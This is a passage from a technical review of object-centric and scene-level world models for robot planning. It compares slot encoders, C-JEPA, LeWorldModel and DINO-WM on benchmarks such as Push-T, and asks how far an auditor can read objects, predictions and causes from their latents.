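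learned slot j = h(true object k).

Suppose a block's true description is (x, y, colour). A slot that contains (x, y, colour) satisfies the theorem, and so does one that contains (x + y, x − y + colour, colour³ + colour). Both slots hold all the information about the block and nothing else, but no single number in the second gives the block's horizontal position. A guarantee that slots match objects therefore addresses only the first question of an audit, what a latent refers to. An auditor still needs a decoder or a probe to read the position.

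*LinSlot* (2026) goes further and proves that the attributes inside a slot can be recovered up to their order, scale and shift. The proof needs stronger assumptions, including that the slot is a sum of separate contributions from each attribute and that the attributes follow a distribution from a particular family. An auditor would then have to work out which number is the horizontal position, and could convert it to centimetres using two blocks at known positions.

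### Slots on photographs and real videos

The theorems don't cover photographs, so evidence about photographs has to come from tests. Researchers were already worried about unfamiliar images in 2022. That year, according to Nazirjonov and colleagues, Dittadi and colleagues ran a controlled study of how well object properties can be predicted from slots on images unlike the training data.

The first big improvement on photographs came in 2023 with DINOSAUR, by Seitzer and colleagues. It reconstructs the features that a large pretrained image network computes for each patch, instead of the pixels. Two patches of a mug may have different colours but similar features, which makes them easier to group. *Unsupervised Structural Scene Decomposition via Foreground-Aware Slot Attention with Pseudo-Mask Guidance* (2025) lists FG-ARI scores on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Slot Attention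 scored 21.4, DINOSAUR 34.3 and the paper's own method 38.7. In 2026, Moon and Heo reached an FG-ARI of 47.9 on COCO, with an mBO of 33.1.

Much recent work on video builds on SlotContrast, which Manasyan and colleagues introduced in 2025. A pretrained network turns each frame into features, Slot Attention groups these into slots, starting from the previous frame's slots, and a decoder reconstructs the features. SlotContrast adds a training loss that encourages each slot to be more similar to its own successor in the next frame than to any other slot. The planner by Nazirjonov and colleagues relies on this consistency to avoid having to match slots between frames.

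Moon and Heo compare several encoders on YouTube-VIS, a set of real videos with labelled objects. STEVE and VideoSAUR are earlier slot encoders, SlotCurri comes from *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum* (2026), and SSync is Moon and Heo's own method.

| Encoder | Year | FG-ARI | mBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEVE | 2022 | 15.0 | 19.1 |
| VideoSAUR | 2023 | 28.9 | 26.3 |
| SlotContrast | 2025 | 38.0 | 33.7 |
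| SlotCurri | 2026 | 44.8 | 35.5 |
| SSync | 2026 | 42.6 | 38.7 |

Scores have more than doubled in four years by one measure and doubled by the other, but an mBO of 38.7 is still low for an audit. If a mask covers an object completely and has an overlap of 0.39, more than 60% of the mask lies outside the object. This dataset's labels also cover only a few prominent objects per video, as Moon and Heo note, so the scores don't measure whether the encoder detected a small object in the corner.

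Tran and colleagues report higher figures on a high-quality version of the same dataset. Their encoder reached an FG-ARI of 70.1, against 49.4 for SlotContrast, and an mBO of 45.8. They also measured HOTA, a standard tracking score out of 100 that reflects both whether a method detects objects and whether it keeps following the right ones. Their encoder scored about 31 and SlotContrast 19. A method can therefore score well on FG-ARI and still track objects poorly, and an auditor who assumes that slot 3 is the cup throughout a real video would often be wrong.

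One paper trained a small network to identify the object in a slot from 41 possible classes. The network's first guess was right 28% of the time with the paper's own slots and 20% of the time with SlotContrast's. Both results are well above chance, but they mean that an object's identity often can't be read easily from a slot learned on real video.

Recent encoders handle occlusion better on rendered scenes. Tran and colleagues selected 53 MOVi-C videos in which an object disappears completely and comes back. They used ARI, which works like FG-ARI but includes the background, and which drops when an object returns in a different slot. Their encoder scored 71.3, compared with 69.1 for RandSF.Q, another recent encoder, and 47.4 for SlotContrast. They still regard long occlusions as unsolved, and *iSEE* (October 2026) also treats occlusion as an open problem for object-centric video models.

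Some developers now make weaker claims about slots. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) describes them as object-centric "components" and does not guarantee that each corresponds to one physical object. The right starting assumption for an auditor is also that a slot may not match a single object. Simple simulated scenes are the exception. On a pushing task with a disc, a T-shaped block and a marked goal, Nazirjonov and colleagues found that SlotContrast gave each of the three its own slot, and that planning success tended to rise with slot quality.

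### Borrowing objects from a segmentation model

If slots are unreliable, a designer could instead get objects from a segmentation model, a network that learns to outline objects from large numbers of images with labelled masks. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue that these models have largely solved the problem of separating objects. They compared two of them, HQES and SAM, with slot encoders on single images from MOVi-E. Neither segmentation model had trained on MOVi-E, whereas FT-Dinosaur, the slot encoder with the best mBO, had.

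| Method | FG-ARI | mBO |
|---|---|---|
| FT-Dinosaur (slots) | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES (segmentation) | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM (segmentation) | 84.7 | 69.7 |

Newer slot encoders have closed only part of this gap. On MOVi-E videos, SSync reached an FG-ARI of 84.0, about the same as SAM on images, but its mBO was 34.8, half of SAM's. Slots seem to tell objects apart about as well as segmentation models do in these scenes, but they spill far more into the background, which FG-ARI does not measure.

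Rubinstein and colleagues also describe a simple way to turn masks into object representations. They grey out everything outside the mask, enlarge what remains and pass the picture to an ordinary image encoder. Because the other objects are missing from the encoder's input, their colours and positions can't leak into the representation, apart from whatever the mask itself lets through. For an auditor, this is an advantage over slots that hold information about more than their own object.

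The approach has a drawback for planning, however, because enlarging the cut-out discards the object's position and size. This hardly matters for classifying images, which was Rubinstein and colleagues' goal, but a planner would have to store both separately. More generally, a mask marks where an object appears in one frame, and a world model must also represent the object's motion, its orientation and whether it is the same object as before. *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026) takes masks as given and still has to train a network to represent what is inside them.

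Here too, a good mask doesn't guarantee that the model has stored useful information about the object. SAM2, a successor to SAM for video, stores a vector of 256 numbers for each object to follow it from frame to frame. In *Beyond the Encoder*, Pistos and Papież (2026) found that these vectors carried information about a tumour's type in medical scans, although the model was trained only to outline tumours. Different ways of preparing the scans changed the amount of this information in the vectors, even when the outlines were about equally good.

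Someone also has to decide which masks matter. Rubinstein and colleagues used HQES masks to remove distracting backgrounds in an image classification test. Accuracy rose from 91.9% to 95.2% when they used the correct answer to help pick the mask, but fell to 88.6% when an automatic method picked it. They consider choosing the mask the main unsolved problem. A planner with a segmentation model has a similar problem, because the model may outline the robot, its gripper or a single jaw, and the right choice depends on the task.

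*SCOUT* (2026) describes a planner that takes its objects from a segmentation model and stores them in a readable state. The segmentation model finds the visible objects in images with depth information, and the system merges several views into slots of seven numbers each: a 3D centre, a 3D size and the probability that the object exists. It keeps additional slots for objects that may be hidden. An auditor could read directly that the planner assumed, say, a 30% chance of something 10 cm wide behind the box, which answers the hidden-obstacle problem better than any learned slot vector. But the seven numbers leave out a lot, including orientation, so they could not represent whether a T-shaped block is turned the right way.

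## Causal-JEPA: successful planning with fragmented slots

A planner can do well even when its slots don't match objects, as Causal-JEPA (C-JEPA) did. *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) introduced the model in February as a much faster alternative to DINO-WM, with a success rate close to DINO-WM's on a pushing task. In August, Nazirjonov and colleagues found that the slots behind that result split objects and mixed them with the background.

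### Training by hiding objects

JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a family of models that predict latent states rather than reconstruct pixels. C-JEPA takes its slots from VideoSAUR, whose weights stay frozen while the predictor learns. VideoSAUR groups the features of DINOv2, the pretrained image network that DINO-WM also uses. In the pushing task, Push-T, a disc has to push a T-shaped block to a target position and angle. C-JEPA uses four slots for this task, nominally one each for the disc, the block, the marked target and the background.

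The predictor is a transformer that receives the slots of three past frames, five time steps apart, and predicts the slots of the next one. It also receives an action vector and a proprioception vector, which describes the robot's sense of its own position (on Push-T, four sensor readings for the disc). C-JEPA keeps these two vectors separate from the slots, which Nam and colleagues found worked better than appending them to the slots. Slot-MPC instead adds the action to every slot.

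During training on Push-T, the procedure hides up to two randomly chosen slots in the past frames. It leaves the earliest frame visible, because slots have no fixed order and the predictor needs to know which object is missing. In place of a hidden slot, the predictor receives

z̃ = φ(z₀) + e,

where z₀ is the same slot in the earliest frame, φ a learned linear map, and e a code for the time step. The loss is the squared distance between predicted and true slots, both for the hidden past and for the future.

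In the tabletop example from the first section, the predictor might receive the arm and the blue block in all three frames but the red block only in the first. Its prediction of where the red block went then has to depend on whether the arm passed through that spot. If the red block were visible throughout, the predictor could often do well by extrapolating from the block's earlier positions. During planning, the predictor receives the whole history.

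### Inspecting a model without a decoder

C-JEPA has no image decoder, so an auditor can't watch a rollout as a sequence of images. VideoSAUR's encoder computes masks from real images, so they are available for the current and goal images but not for predicted slots. Nam and colleagues show predicted trajectories for PHYRE, a collection of physics puzzles, but don't state how they rendered them.

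An auditor can use probes instead. Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, trained linear probes on the slots from C-JEPA's own Push-T encoder. The probes estimated the block's position to within about 5 pixels and its angle to within 1.5 degrees, whereas simple guessing would have been off by 113 pixels and 92 degrees. An auditor can therefore read the current scene quite well from the slots, at least with a simulator to supply the labels.

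Predictions were less accurate. When Resani and Shi trained their own version of C-JEPA's predictor on these slots and probed its output, the block's position was off by 39 pixels. The test was hard because it reversed a correlation from training between a pattern in the image border and contact between the disc and the block.

Probes also show only what someone thought to label. If a visitor leaves a cup on the table, a probe for the blue block won't show it, while a decoded image might. Since the slots are frozen, an auditor could train a decoder on them without altering the planner. But developers have less reason to provide a decoder if the model works without one. SlotFormer, an earlier slot predictor, fell from 79% to 45% accuracy on a set of questions about videos when Nam and colleagues removed image reconstruction from its training. C-JEPA reached 84% with the same encoder and no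 reconstruction.

*Slot-JEPA* (October 2026) makes predictions visible without decoding an image. It keeps the contents of each slot fixed during planning and predicts only its mask, which an auditor can lay over the camera picture. Its main planning cost measures how far each predicted mask would have to move to cover the goal mask. Unlike the mask costs in OP3 and Slot-MPC, this cost is lower for a near miss than for a distant one even when the two masks don't overlap. Adding it to a pixel-by-pixel mask cost raised success on Push-T from 82% to 92% in 50 test cases, so a readable cost need not hurt planning.

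### Nearly as good as patches on Push-T

Nam and colleagues started from DINO-WM and changed one part at a time.

| World model | Vectors per frame | Success on Push-T |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 196 patches of 384 numbers | 91.33% |
| Slots with DINO-WM's predictor | 6 of 128 numbers | 60.67% |
| Slots with the JEPA predictor | 6 of 128 numbers | 76.00% |
| C-JEPA (JEPA predictor, objects hidden in training) | 6 of 128 numbers | 88.67% |

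Replacing patches with slots lowered the success rate by about 31 percentage points, and the new predictor and training method recovered nearly all of that loss. If each figure covers three runs of 50 episodes, the remaining gap to DINO-WM is four episodes out of 150. C-JEPA uses about 1% as many numbers per frame as DINO-WM, counting the action and proprioception vectors. Planning for 50 episodes took C-JEPA 673 seconds, compared with 5,763 for DINO-WM.

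The gain from hiding slots does not seem to depend much on hiding whole objects. When Nam and colleagues hid individual slots at random moments, so that the same object often remained visible in a neighbouring frame, the success rate was 84.67%, six fewer successes in 150 episodes than when they hid whole objects. Hiding contiguous stretches of slots and frames did much worse, at 55.33%.

The planner searches with the cross-entropy method, using the same settings as LeWorldModel. Each plan covers 25 actions, and the disc carries out all of them before the planner receives a new observation. An episode allows 50 actions, so an auditor has only two plans to examine, but a wrong prediction can go uncorrected for half the episode.

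The cost sums squared distances between matched slots, as in Slot-MPC, and adds a similar distance for proprioception, which does not come from the slots. The goal therefore includes both an image and a sensor reading of where the disc should end up, so the disc effectively counts twice, once through its slot and once through its sensors. An auditor who listed only the slot terms would miss part of what determined the plan.

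### Counterfactual questions about videos

C-JEPA's largest gain is on CLEVRER, a set of computer-generated videos of colliding objects, paired with questions. Some questions are counterfactual, such as what would have happened without the red cube. C-JEPA takes 128 frames as input and predicts 32 more, and a separate network called ALOE learns to answer the questions from the slots.

Hiding four of the seven slots during training raised the system's accuracy on counterfactual questions from 47.68% to 68.81%. The best number to hide depends on the encoder. With SAVi slots, hiding two raised accuracy from 41.10% to 60.19%, but hiding four lowered it to 34.06%. As on Push-T, hiding whole objects was not essential, since hiding a similar share of slots at random gave 68.88%.

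For the counterfactual questions, C-JEPA continues the video that actually happened rather than simulating the scene without the red cube. ALOE, which has trained on thousands of videos with labelled questions, supplies the answer. The result is good evidence that C-JEPA's slots carry more information about interactions. But an auditor who wants to know whether an arm swerved because of the blue block needs the model to predict and plan correctly after someone removes that block's slot, which the CLEVRER test doesn't measure.

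### The interaction theorem

Nam and colleagues also prove that hiding objects forces the best possible predictor to use the rest of the scene. Let zᵢ be the hidden state of object i, and let Z₋ᵢ be everything the predictor can still see, including the object's earliest frame. The influence neighbourhood N(i) is a smallest part of Z₋ᵢ that is as informative about the hidden state as all of it:

p(zᵢ | Z₋ᵢ) = p(zᵢ | N(i)).

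The theorem states that the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of zᵢ given N(i), and that a predictor which fails to use the information in N(i) has a higher error. The proof splits the error of any prediction h into two parts:

E‖zᵢ − h‖² = E‖zᵢ − m‖² + E‖m − h‖²,

where m is the mean of zᵢ given everything visible. No predictor can reduce the first part. The second is zero only if h equals m.

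Suppose the red block stays put when the arm misses it and moves 4 cm when the arm hits it, and each happens half the time. A predictor that ignores the arm does best by always guessing 2 cm, and its squared error is always 4. A predictor that takes the arm's path into account can get the error down to zero. (Strictly, the argument covers only information that changes the mean. If the arm's path changed just the spread of possible positions, ignoring it would cost nothing.)

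The theorem assumes that each slot corresponds to a coherent object-level variable. Nam and colleagues require each slot to carry information about the same thing over time, though it need not match an object a person would name. They note that hiding slots has less of the intended effect when this requirement isn't met. If two slots each hold half of the red block, the predictor can recover the hidden half from the visible one. It then learns how the halves move together, which doesn't help it predict what the arm will do to the block.

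Even with perfect slots, the result is weaker than it sounds, because the visible context includes the action and the proprioceptive reading. When the disc is hidden on Push-T, the proprioceptive reading still gives its position. The smallest sufficient set may then contain no other object, in which case the predictor can predict the disc optimally without learning anything about contact. It would still need to learn about contact to recover a hidden block.

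The theorem also concerns training, when part of the history is missing. At planning time the predictor receives every object's past and could rely on that instead of on interactions. Nam and colleagues argue that what it learned about interactions should carry over, because the same dynamics apply in both cases. This is plausible, but an argument about what an ideal predictor needs does not establish what the trained network uses.

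### What "causal" means in the name

The method changes what the predictor can see, not what happened in the recorded scene, so Nam and colleagues do not claim to identify causes. By "causal" they mean that the model predicts later states from earlier ones and that these dependencies stay stable when objects are hidden. The paper's subtitle changed from "Object-Level Latent Interventions" in an earlier version to "Object-Level Latent Masking" in the final one. The plain-language summary on the conference page for *Causal-JEPA* compares the method to asking what an object would be like if one could see only the rest of the scene.

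An influence neighbourhood can easily include things that are not causes. If a hidden ball strikes a visible one, the visible ball's motion helps locate the hidden ball, even though that motion is an effect of the collision. If someone outside the picture tilts the table, the red and blue blocks slide together, and each block's motion predicts the other's well although neither pushes the other. An auditor who read the neighbourhood as a list of causes would be wrong in both cases.

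To learn what an action causes, Resani and Shi saved the complete state of a simulator and ran it twice from there, once with the action and once without. Everything else was identical, so any difference between the two futures was the effect of the action. They then tested whether models could tell which actions would move the block. The score was the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen action that moves the block above a randomly chosen one that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance.

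Resani and Shi's version of C-JEPA scored 0.49, which is about chance. A model that saw the paired futures as ordinary training examples scored 0.67, and one also trained on the differences scored 0.69. The border pattern with its reversed relation to contact was present here too, so the chance-level score may partly reflect reliance on that pattern. Their version also lacked proprioceptive input, which matters a great deal for this training method. The result is a reason not to assume that a C-JEPA-style model has learned the effects of its actions, but it doesn't show whether the original C-JEPA has.

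### Reading the attention between slots

The predictor's attention weights set how much each vector draws on the others, so an auditor might use them to map which objects the model uses to predict a given one. Nam and colleagues examined such maps on PHYRE. In their illustrated example, C-JEPA's attention concentrates on the slot of an object that affects another's motion, while the same model trained without hidden slots spreads its attention more widely and gives much of it to less relevant slots. C-JEPA's predicted trajectories also look more physically plausible, for example when an early collision should change a later fall.

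These maps show a few selected cases, and PHYRE has no record of the true interactions to compare them with. Nam and colleagues call the maps a qualitative proxy. Their theory shows that some optimal predictors concentrate their attention on the influence neighbourhood, but it doesn't show that training finds one of these predictors, so it doesn't guarantee that the maps are more than a proxy.

Each attention weight also applies to a single layer, and C-JEPA's predictor has six layers with 16 sets of weights each. After the first layer, the vector in the blue block's position may already contain information about the arm, so later layers that attend to the blue block could be using that information. A more direct test is to replace the arm's slot with one from another frame, run the predictor again and measure how much the red block's predicted slot changes. This shows what the prediction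 depends on, but the auditor needs the world or a simulator to check whether the arm really moves the block.

Resani and Shi show that a readable map can be wrong. They modeled an artificial system with four objects and three irrelevant variables, using an explicit gate to select the slot in which an action first takes effect. In training, the irrelevant variables had varied along with the actions. The gate selected an irrelevant variable in every test case, so its clear, confident account of where the action entered would have misled an auditor. When they trained the gate on which slot changed first in the paired simulations, and also adjusted how sharply it selects, it was right in 99.95% of cases.

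A long gap between frames can also make a map less accurate. C-JEPA's frames are five time steps apart, which may be enough for the arm to hit the red block and the red block to hit the blue one. The map could then link the arm directly to the blue block. In a second artificial system, Resani and Shi let two stages of such a chain pass between observations. The accuracy of the direct links their model learned fell from 0.999 to 0.549 (where 1 is perfect), while its prediction error hardly changed.

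### The retest with better slots

Nazirjonov and colleagues visualized the masks of C-JEPA's VideoSAUR slots on Push-T. The slots divide the image into neighbouring regions whose borders cut across the disc and the block, and parts of both share slots with the background. If an object-centric design helps planning because each slot holds an object, this model should plan badly.

To find out why it doesn't, they trained the same kind of predictor on VideoSAUR slots and on the cleaner slots of SlotContrast. They varied how many slots were hidden in training and whether the model received proprioception. The figures are success rates on Push-T, averaged over three runs of 50 goals.

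| Slots | Proprioception | None hidden | One hidden | Two hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | yes | 85.3% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| SlotContrast | no | 84.7% | 72.0% | 34.0% |
| VideoSAUR | yes | 73.3% | 85.3% | 83.3% |
| VideoSAUR | no | 74.7% | 52.0% | 49.3% |

The third row broadly reproduces the original result, with a gain of 12 points from hiding one slot. The fourth row changes how to interpret this result, because without proprioception, hiding slots makes planning much worse with either encoder. Proprioception alone has no effect on planning with VideoSAUR. Planning improves only when slot hiding and proprioception are combined, and only with the poor slots.

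Nazirjonov and colleagues suggest that the hidden-slot training relies on a proprioceptive shortcut rather than on visual interactions between objects. This fits the gap in the theorem. When training hides the disc, a predictor with access to the sensors can learn to infer the disc's position from them, which would help later if the disc's own slot is unreliable. A predictor without sensors has to guess where a freely moving disc went, often from a block that the disc hasn't touched. The experiment doesn't directly show that the network works this way, but one could test this by feeding a trained model a false sensor reading and checking whether the predicted disc position matches the false reading or the image.

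In the last column, with two slots hidden and no proprioception, the fragmented slots surprisingly do better than the clean ones (49.3% against 34.0%). One possible reason is that hiding a fragmented slot leaves parts of the object visible in other slots, so the training task remains solvable, while hiding a clean slot removes the whole object.

SlotContrast slots reach 84.7% without the aid of hidden slots or sensors. That is one fewer successful episode out of 150 than C-JEPA's full recipe achieved in the same retest. This helps auditors, because the simpler model combines well-bound slots with a cost function made up only of slot terms.

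The ten-point difference between the two encoders in their bare form is harder to interpret because SlotContrast used DINOv3, a newer image network than VideoSAUR's DINOv2, and better features may account for some of the difference. For a cleaner comparison, Nazirjonov and colleagues saved SlotContrast at different stages of its training and trained a world model on each version, keeping the predictor design and planner the same. Planning success correlated strongly with slot quality, at 0.96 for FG-ARI (object separation) and 0.94 for mBO (mask overlap). The gains levelled off once the slots were good.

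But an encoder also improves in other ways as it trains. Later versions probably store positions more precisely, which would help a planner however the information is divided among slots. The correlation is strong evidence that a better-trained slot encoder improves planning, but somewhat weaker evidence that binding is the reason.

On OGBench-Cube, in which a simulated robot arm moves a small cube, planning success levelled off much earlier. The large arm dominates both quality scores there, as the previous section described. The task also leaves less room for improvement, because random actions succeed 48% of the time. An episode counts as a success if the cube ends within 4 cm of its target, wherever the arm is. The bare SlotContrast model reached 72.7%, and hiding one slot brought this to 70.0%, a difference within the variation between runs.

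### Why good planning does not certify the slots

Despite the correlation, a high success rate does not reliably indicate that the slots are sound, as VideoSAUR's 74.7% and C-JEPA's 88.67% both suggest. A small calculation shows how a planner can be unaffected by the way its slots divide the scene.

Suppose one number describes the disc and one the block, and that a rollout ends with each of them 1 unit too far to the right. With clean slots, the cost has a term of 1 for the disc and a term of 1 for the block. Now suppose the encoder mixes the two objects, so that the slots contain

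(disc + block)/√2 and (disc − block)/√2.

The first slot is off by 2/√2, which contributes 2 to the cost, and the second is off by 0. The total is 2 in both cases, and the two totals will match for every other candidate plan too, because this kind of mixing is a rotation, which preserves total squared distance. If the predictions are equally accurate and the pairing of slots stays fixed, the planner chooses the same actions. But the auditor sees one slot exactly at its goal and one far away, although both objects are out of place by the same amount.

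This type of planner needs the slots to contain enough information between them. VideoSAUR's slots seem to, given how precisely Resani and Shi could read the block's position from them. But unless a probe is restricted to a single slot, its accuracy only shows that the information is somewhere among the four. An auditor needs each object's information to be in one slot, and having it there doesn't lower the total cost.

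Clean slots could still help planning by making the dynamics easier to learn, since the predictor would not have to separate the disc from the block first. One could test this by using a rotation to mix good SlotContrast slots, as above, and training a new predictor on the mixed slots. A rotation loses no information, so any drop in success would be due to losing the division into objects.

A model without clean object slots can also plan well while being less readable than its competitors. *Hamiltonian JEPA* (2026) describes a latent world model that planned at least about as well as its competitors on every task tested. On Push-T, however, probes recovered the block's position and angle more accurately from LeWorldModel and another competitor. The new model was more readable only for the disc, which the actions control directly.

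The auditor therefore has to check the slots themselves. In C-JEPA's case, drawing the masks was enough to expose the problem.

### New colours, sizes and shapes

Supporters of object-centric models often expect them to handle unfamiliar scenes better, because a model that stores the block separately should be less affected when something else changes. Nazirjonov and colleagues tested this by comparing their SlotContrast planner with DINO-WM and LeWorldModel. They trained each world model on one version of a task, then changed one feature at a time.

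When the disc, the block or the target on Push-T changed colour, the slot planner kept the highest success rates. DINO-WM's success rate fell moderately, and LeWorldModel's collapsed. All three had difficulty with a new background colour, and LeWorldModel again did worst. On OGBench-Cube, the slot planner and DINO-WM both stayed close to their normal performance under every change. LeWorldModel still performed adequately when the cube was recoloured or resized, but a different floor colour or a camera turned by five degrees brought it near the level of random actions.

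This only modestly supports object slots, because DINO-WM has none and was nearly as robust. Both DINO-WM and the slot planner use a frozen image encoder pretrained on a huge variety of pictures, whereas LeWorldModel learned its encoder from the task's own images. Nazirjonov and colleagues also conclude that the pretrained features are probably the main source of the robustness.

Other tests of DINO-WM were less favourable. In *stable-worldmodel-v1* (2026), a reproduction of DINO-WM reached 94% on Push-T with goals from expert demonstrations but only 12% with goals from random movements. Under new colours, it scored between 10% and 20%. These colour results conflict sharply with the retest if they used expert goals, but not if they used random goals, because the planner was already failing on those. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a later paper on the same software, also reports that success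 drops steeply for most models under mild visual changes. DINO-WM's robustness therefore remains uncertain.

Every model in the retest failed when shapes changed. For example, the tests replaced the disc with a square or a plus sign, and the T with an L or a straight bar. A new shape touches and turns differently when pushed, so a model that learned how a T moves will predict the wrong motion for an L. This could happen even if the L-shaped block had its own slot and a perfect mask, so an auditor who checked only the slots would miss a physically impossible rollout.

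*Slot-JEPA* did better on a similar test with unfamiliar block shapes, succeeding in 58% of 50 cases, compared with 28% for DINO-WM and 30% for LeWorldModel. Its slots don't explain all of this advantage. A patch-based model with the encoder that *Slot-JEPA* started from reached 46%, and *Slot-JEPA* itself fell to 40% with a more conventional predictor. The original predictor can draw on a memory of movements already observed in the same environment, which may help it adjust to how a new block behaves.

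Comparing each rollout with what the camera records afterwards is worth logging, but it may not reveal such failures. *stable-worldmodel* reports that when LeWorldModel was tested on Push-T, the prediction errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped, even in scenes that differed strongly from the training data, so no simple threshold on the error would have separated the two.

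## LeWorldModel and DINO-WM: reading predictions without object slots

A probe may be able to read the blue block's position from a latent that describes the whole scene, without a slot for the block. If the same probe also works on predicted latents, it shows where the planner expects each object to end up, and the auditor does not have to check whether a slot holds one whole block or work out which slots to compare. This is the best argument for auditing scene-level models. The argument is strong for positions, weaker for other quantities, and weakest for explaining why the planner preferred one plan.

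### One vector for the whole scene

LeWorldModel compresses each camera image into 192 numbers. Its encoder and predictor learn together from recorded images and actions, without rewards, labels or a pretrained network. The training loss is

loss = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + 0.1 × SIGReg(Z),

where zₜ₊₁ is the encoding of the next image and ẑₜ₊₁ the model's prediction of it. With the first term alone, the encoder could map every image to the same vector, which would be perfectly predictable and useless. Researchers call this failure collapse. The second term prevents it by projecting a batch of latents (Z) onto 1,024 random directions and penalising projections that don't look like a standard Gaussian distribution. The latents therefore have to spread out evenly.

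Neither term in LeWorldModel's loss involves objects, and the Gaussian is the same in every direction. The loss therefore doesn't favor storing information about the red block in any particular coordinates of the embedding, so an auditor has to look for it with a probe.

### What probes can read

*LeWorldModel* uses two kinds of probe. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the latent's numbers. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network, which can also recover information that a weighted sum can't. The table gives the correlation between each probe's output and the true value, where 1 is perfect. The first three rows come from Push-T and the rest from OGBench-Cube.

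| Quantity | LeWorldModel, linear | LeWorldModel, nonlinear | DINO-WM, linear | DINO-WM, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc position | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.977 | 0.999 |
| Block position | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Block angle | 0.902 | 0.990 | 0.979 | 0.995 |
| Cube position | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.998 |
| Gripper position | 0.991 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| Gripper rotation | 0.124 | 0.213 | 0.828 | 0.917 |
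| Joint velocity | 0.095 | 0.386 | 0.763 | 0.852 |
| Cube rotation | 0.062 | 0.164 | 0.176 | 0.304 |

Positions are easy to read from both models, although neither has slots. LeWorldModel's latent contains almost nothing about how the gripper is turned, and no probe can fix that. DINO-WM does much better on this quantity, perhaps because its image encoder, DINOv2, learned from about 124 million varied pictures. Both do badly on the cube's rotation. (A plain cube looks the same after a quarter turn, which may be part of the reason.)

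A probe's output can correlate highly with the true values and still have large errors. DINO-WM's linear probe for the disc's position has a correlation of 0.977 but a mean squared error of 1.888, compared with 0.052 for LeWorldModel. The DINO-WM probe's output rises and falls with the true position but is badly off in scale or offset. An auditor needs the error in physical units, since success can depend on a centimetre or two, as it did in Hara and Suzuki's stacking task.

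Good probe results also don't imply good planning. In Two-Room, where a dot has to pass through a doorway, the linear probe's correlation was 0.996 for LeWorldModel and 0.824 for DINO-WM, but DINO-WM reached the goal more often.

The LeWorldModel paper also trains a decoder after the model itself is finished. On Push-T, the decoded rollouts follow the real disc and block closely. On OGBench-Cube, they show the cube moving correctly but lose the gripper's angle, as the probe results suggested they would. Training the decoder afterwards seems better than making image reconstruction part of the model's training, which lowered success on Push-T from 96% to 86%.

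### Reading a predicted state

An auditor can forecast the blue block's path by running the planner's chosen actions through the world model and applying a position probe to the predicted latent at each step. Other probes give paths for the red block and the arm. Each probe is for a known object, so the auditor knows from the start which object each path belongs to.

A designer can put such readings into the planning cost. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, did this with LeWorldModel in a simple game. The planner has to move a red ball to a target without touching white balls that bounce around by themselves. A small network, trained along with the model, reads the balls' positions from each predicted latent, and the cost becomes

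C = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖² + λ Σₜ Σⱼ max(0, 2r − dₜⱼ)².

The first part is the usual distance between the final predicted latent and the goal latent. In the second part, dₜⱼ is the predicted distance between the centres of the red ball and white ball j at step t, r is a ball's radius, and λ sets the weight. The second part is zero unless the red ball is predicted to overlap a white ball.

With five white balls and the larger of two training sets, the added penalty raised the share of collision-free runs from 80% to 91%. Overall success rose only from 63.7% to 65.3%, because the red ball ended up further from its target on average. An auditor could log the penalty for each pair of balls at each step, and these values would have helped determine the action. The cost is thus partly object-wise without using slots, and it covers the whole rollout, whereas Slot-MPC's covers only the last step.

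### What the probe needs

Someone has to choose and label the quantities in advance. Otherwise the model can leave out an object that matters for planning, as happened in the same ball game. Zhu and colleagues trained an ordinary LeWorldModel on scenes with one red and one white ball. A linear probe read the white ball's position with a correlation of 0.997 and the red ball's with 0.159, and a nonlinear probe did no better on the red ball. The model had almost entirely left out the red ball, which it was supposed to control, and planning succeeded in 1.1% of cases. SIGReg did not prevent the omission because the white ball alone varied enough to keep the latents spread out.

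Training the model to also predict the objects' outlines raised the red ball's correlation to 0.997 and planning success to 92.4%. The outline labels need not be perfect. With three white balls, shifting the outlines' edges by about 1% of the image width lowered success from 81% to 76%, still far above the ordinary model's rate. Zhu and colleagues also showed that pretrained networks that find and track objects can produce the labels automatically, though their main experiments used labels from the simulator.

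The omission was easy to find with a probe here because it was obvious which two balls to look for. In a cluttered scene, an auditor could overlook one. Comparing a decoded latent with the camera image would help, whether or not the model has slots.

Identical objects cause a different problem. With six white balls, the nonlinear probe's correlation for their positions was 0.66 even in the improved model, compared with nearly 1 for the red ball. Part of this drop may come from the labels, because a probe has no way to identify "ball 4" among six identical balls. Zhu and colleagues avoided that ambiguity in training by using the sum of a code for each ball as the target, which doesn't depend on the balls' order. When they instead matched predicted balls to true ones with the Hungarian algorithm in every frame, success with three white balls fell from 81% to under 2%. A model without slots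 can therefore still have a matching problem when objects look alike.

### When the probe meets a state it has never seen

A probe learns from encodings of real images. A predicted latent may drift into a region where no real image would land, and the probe will still output a position. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, propose a check that they call latent rollout consistency. It compares the latent predicted H steps ahead with the latent that the encoder computes once those steps have really happened:

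LRC(H) = R²(encoded latent at step H, predicted latent at step H).

A score of 100% means the predictions match perfectly. Three models, including LeWorldModel, were tested on tasks such as CartPole, in which a moving cart has to swing a pole upright. When the models learned from pixels, the pole angles read from their rollouts diverged from the real ones within 30 steps. The probes read positions from real images with low error, but velocities were harder to read. If a model encodes the pole's angle correctly but not its speed, its rollout will start correctly and then drift from the real motion.

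One of their experiments shows that a probe's accuracy on real images is a poor measure of how well a world model predicts. They used the CartPole simulator itself as the world model and added noise to its transitions. Probes recovered the state perfectly at every noise level because it was stored in plain form, but the noise still lowered both the planner's reward and latent rollout consistency.

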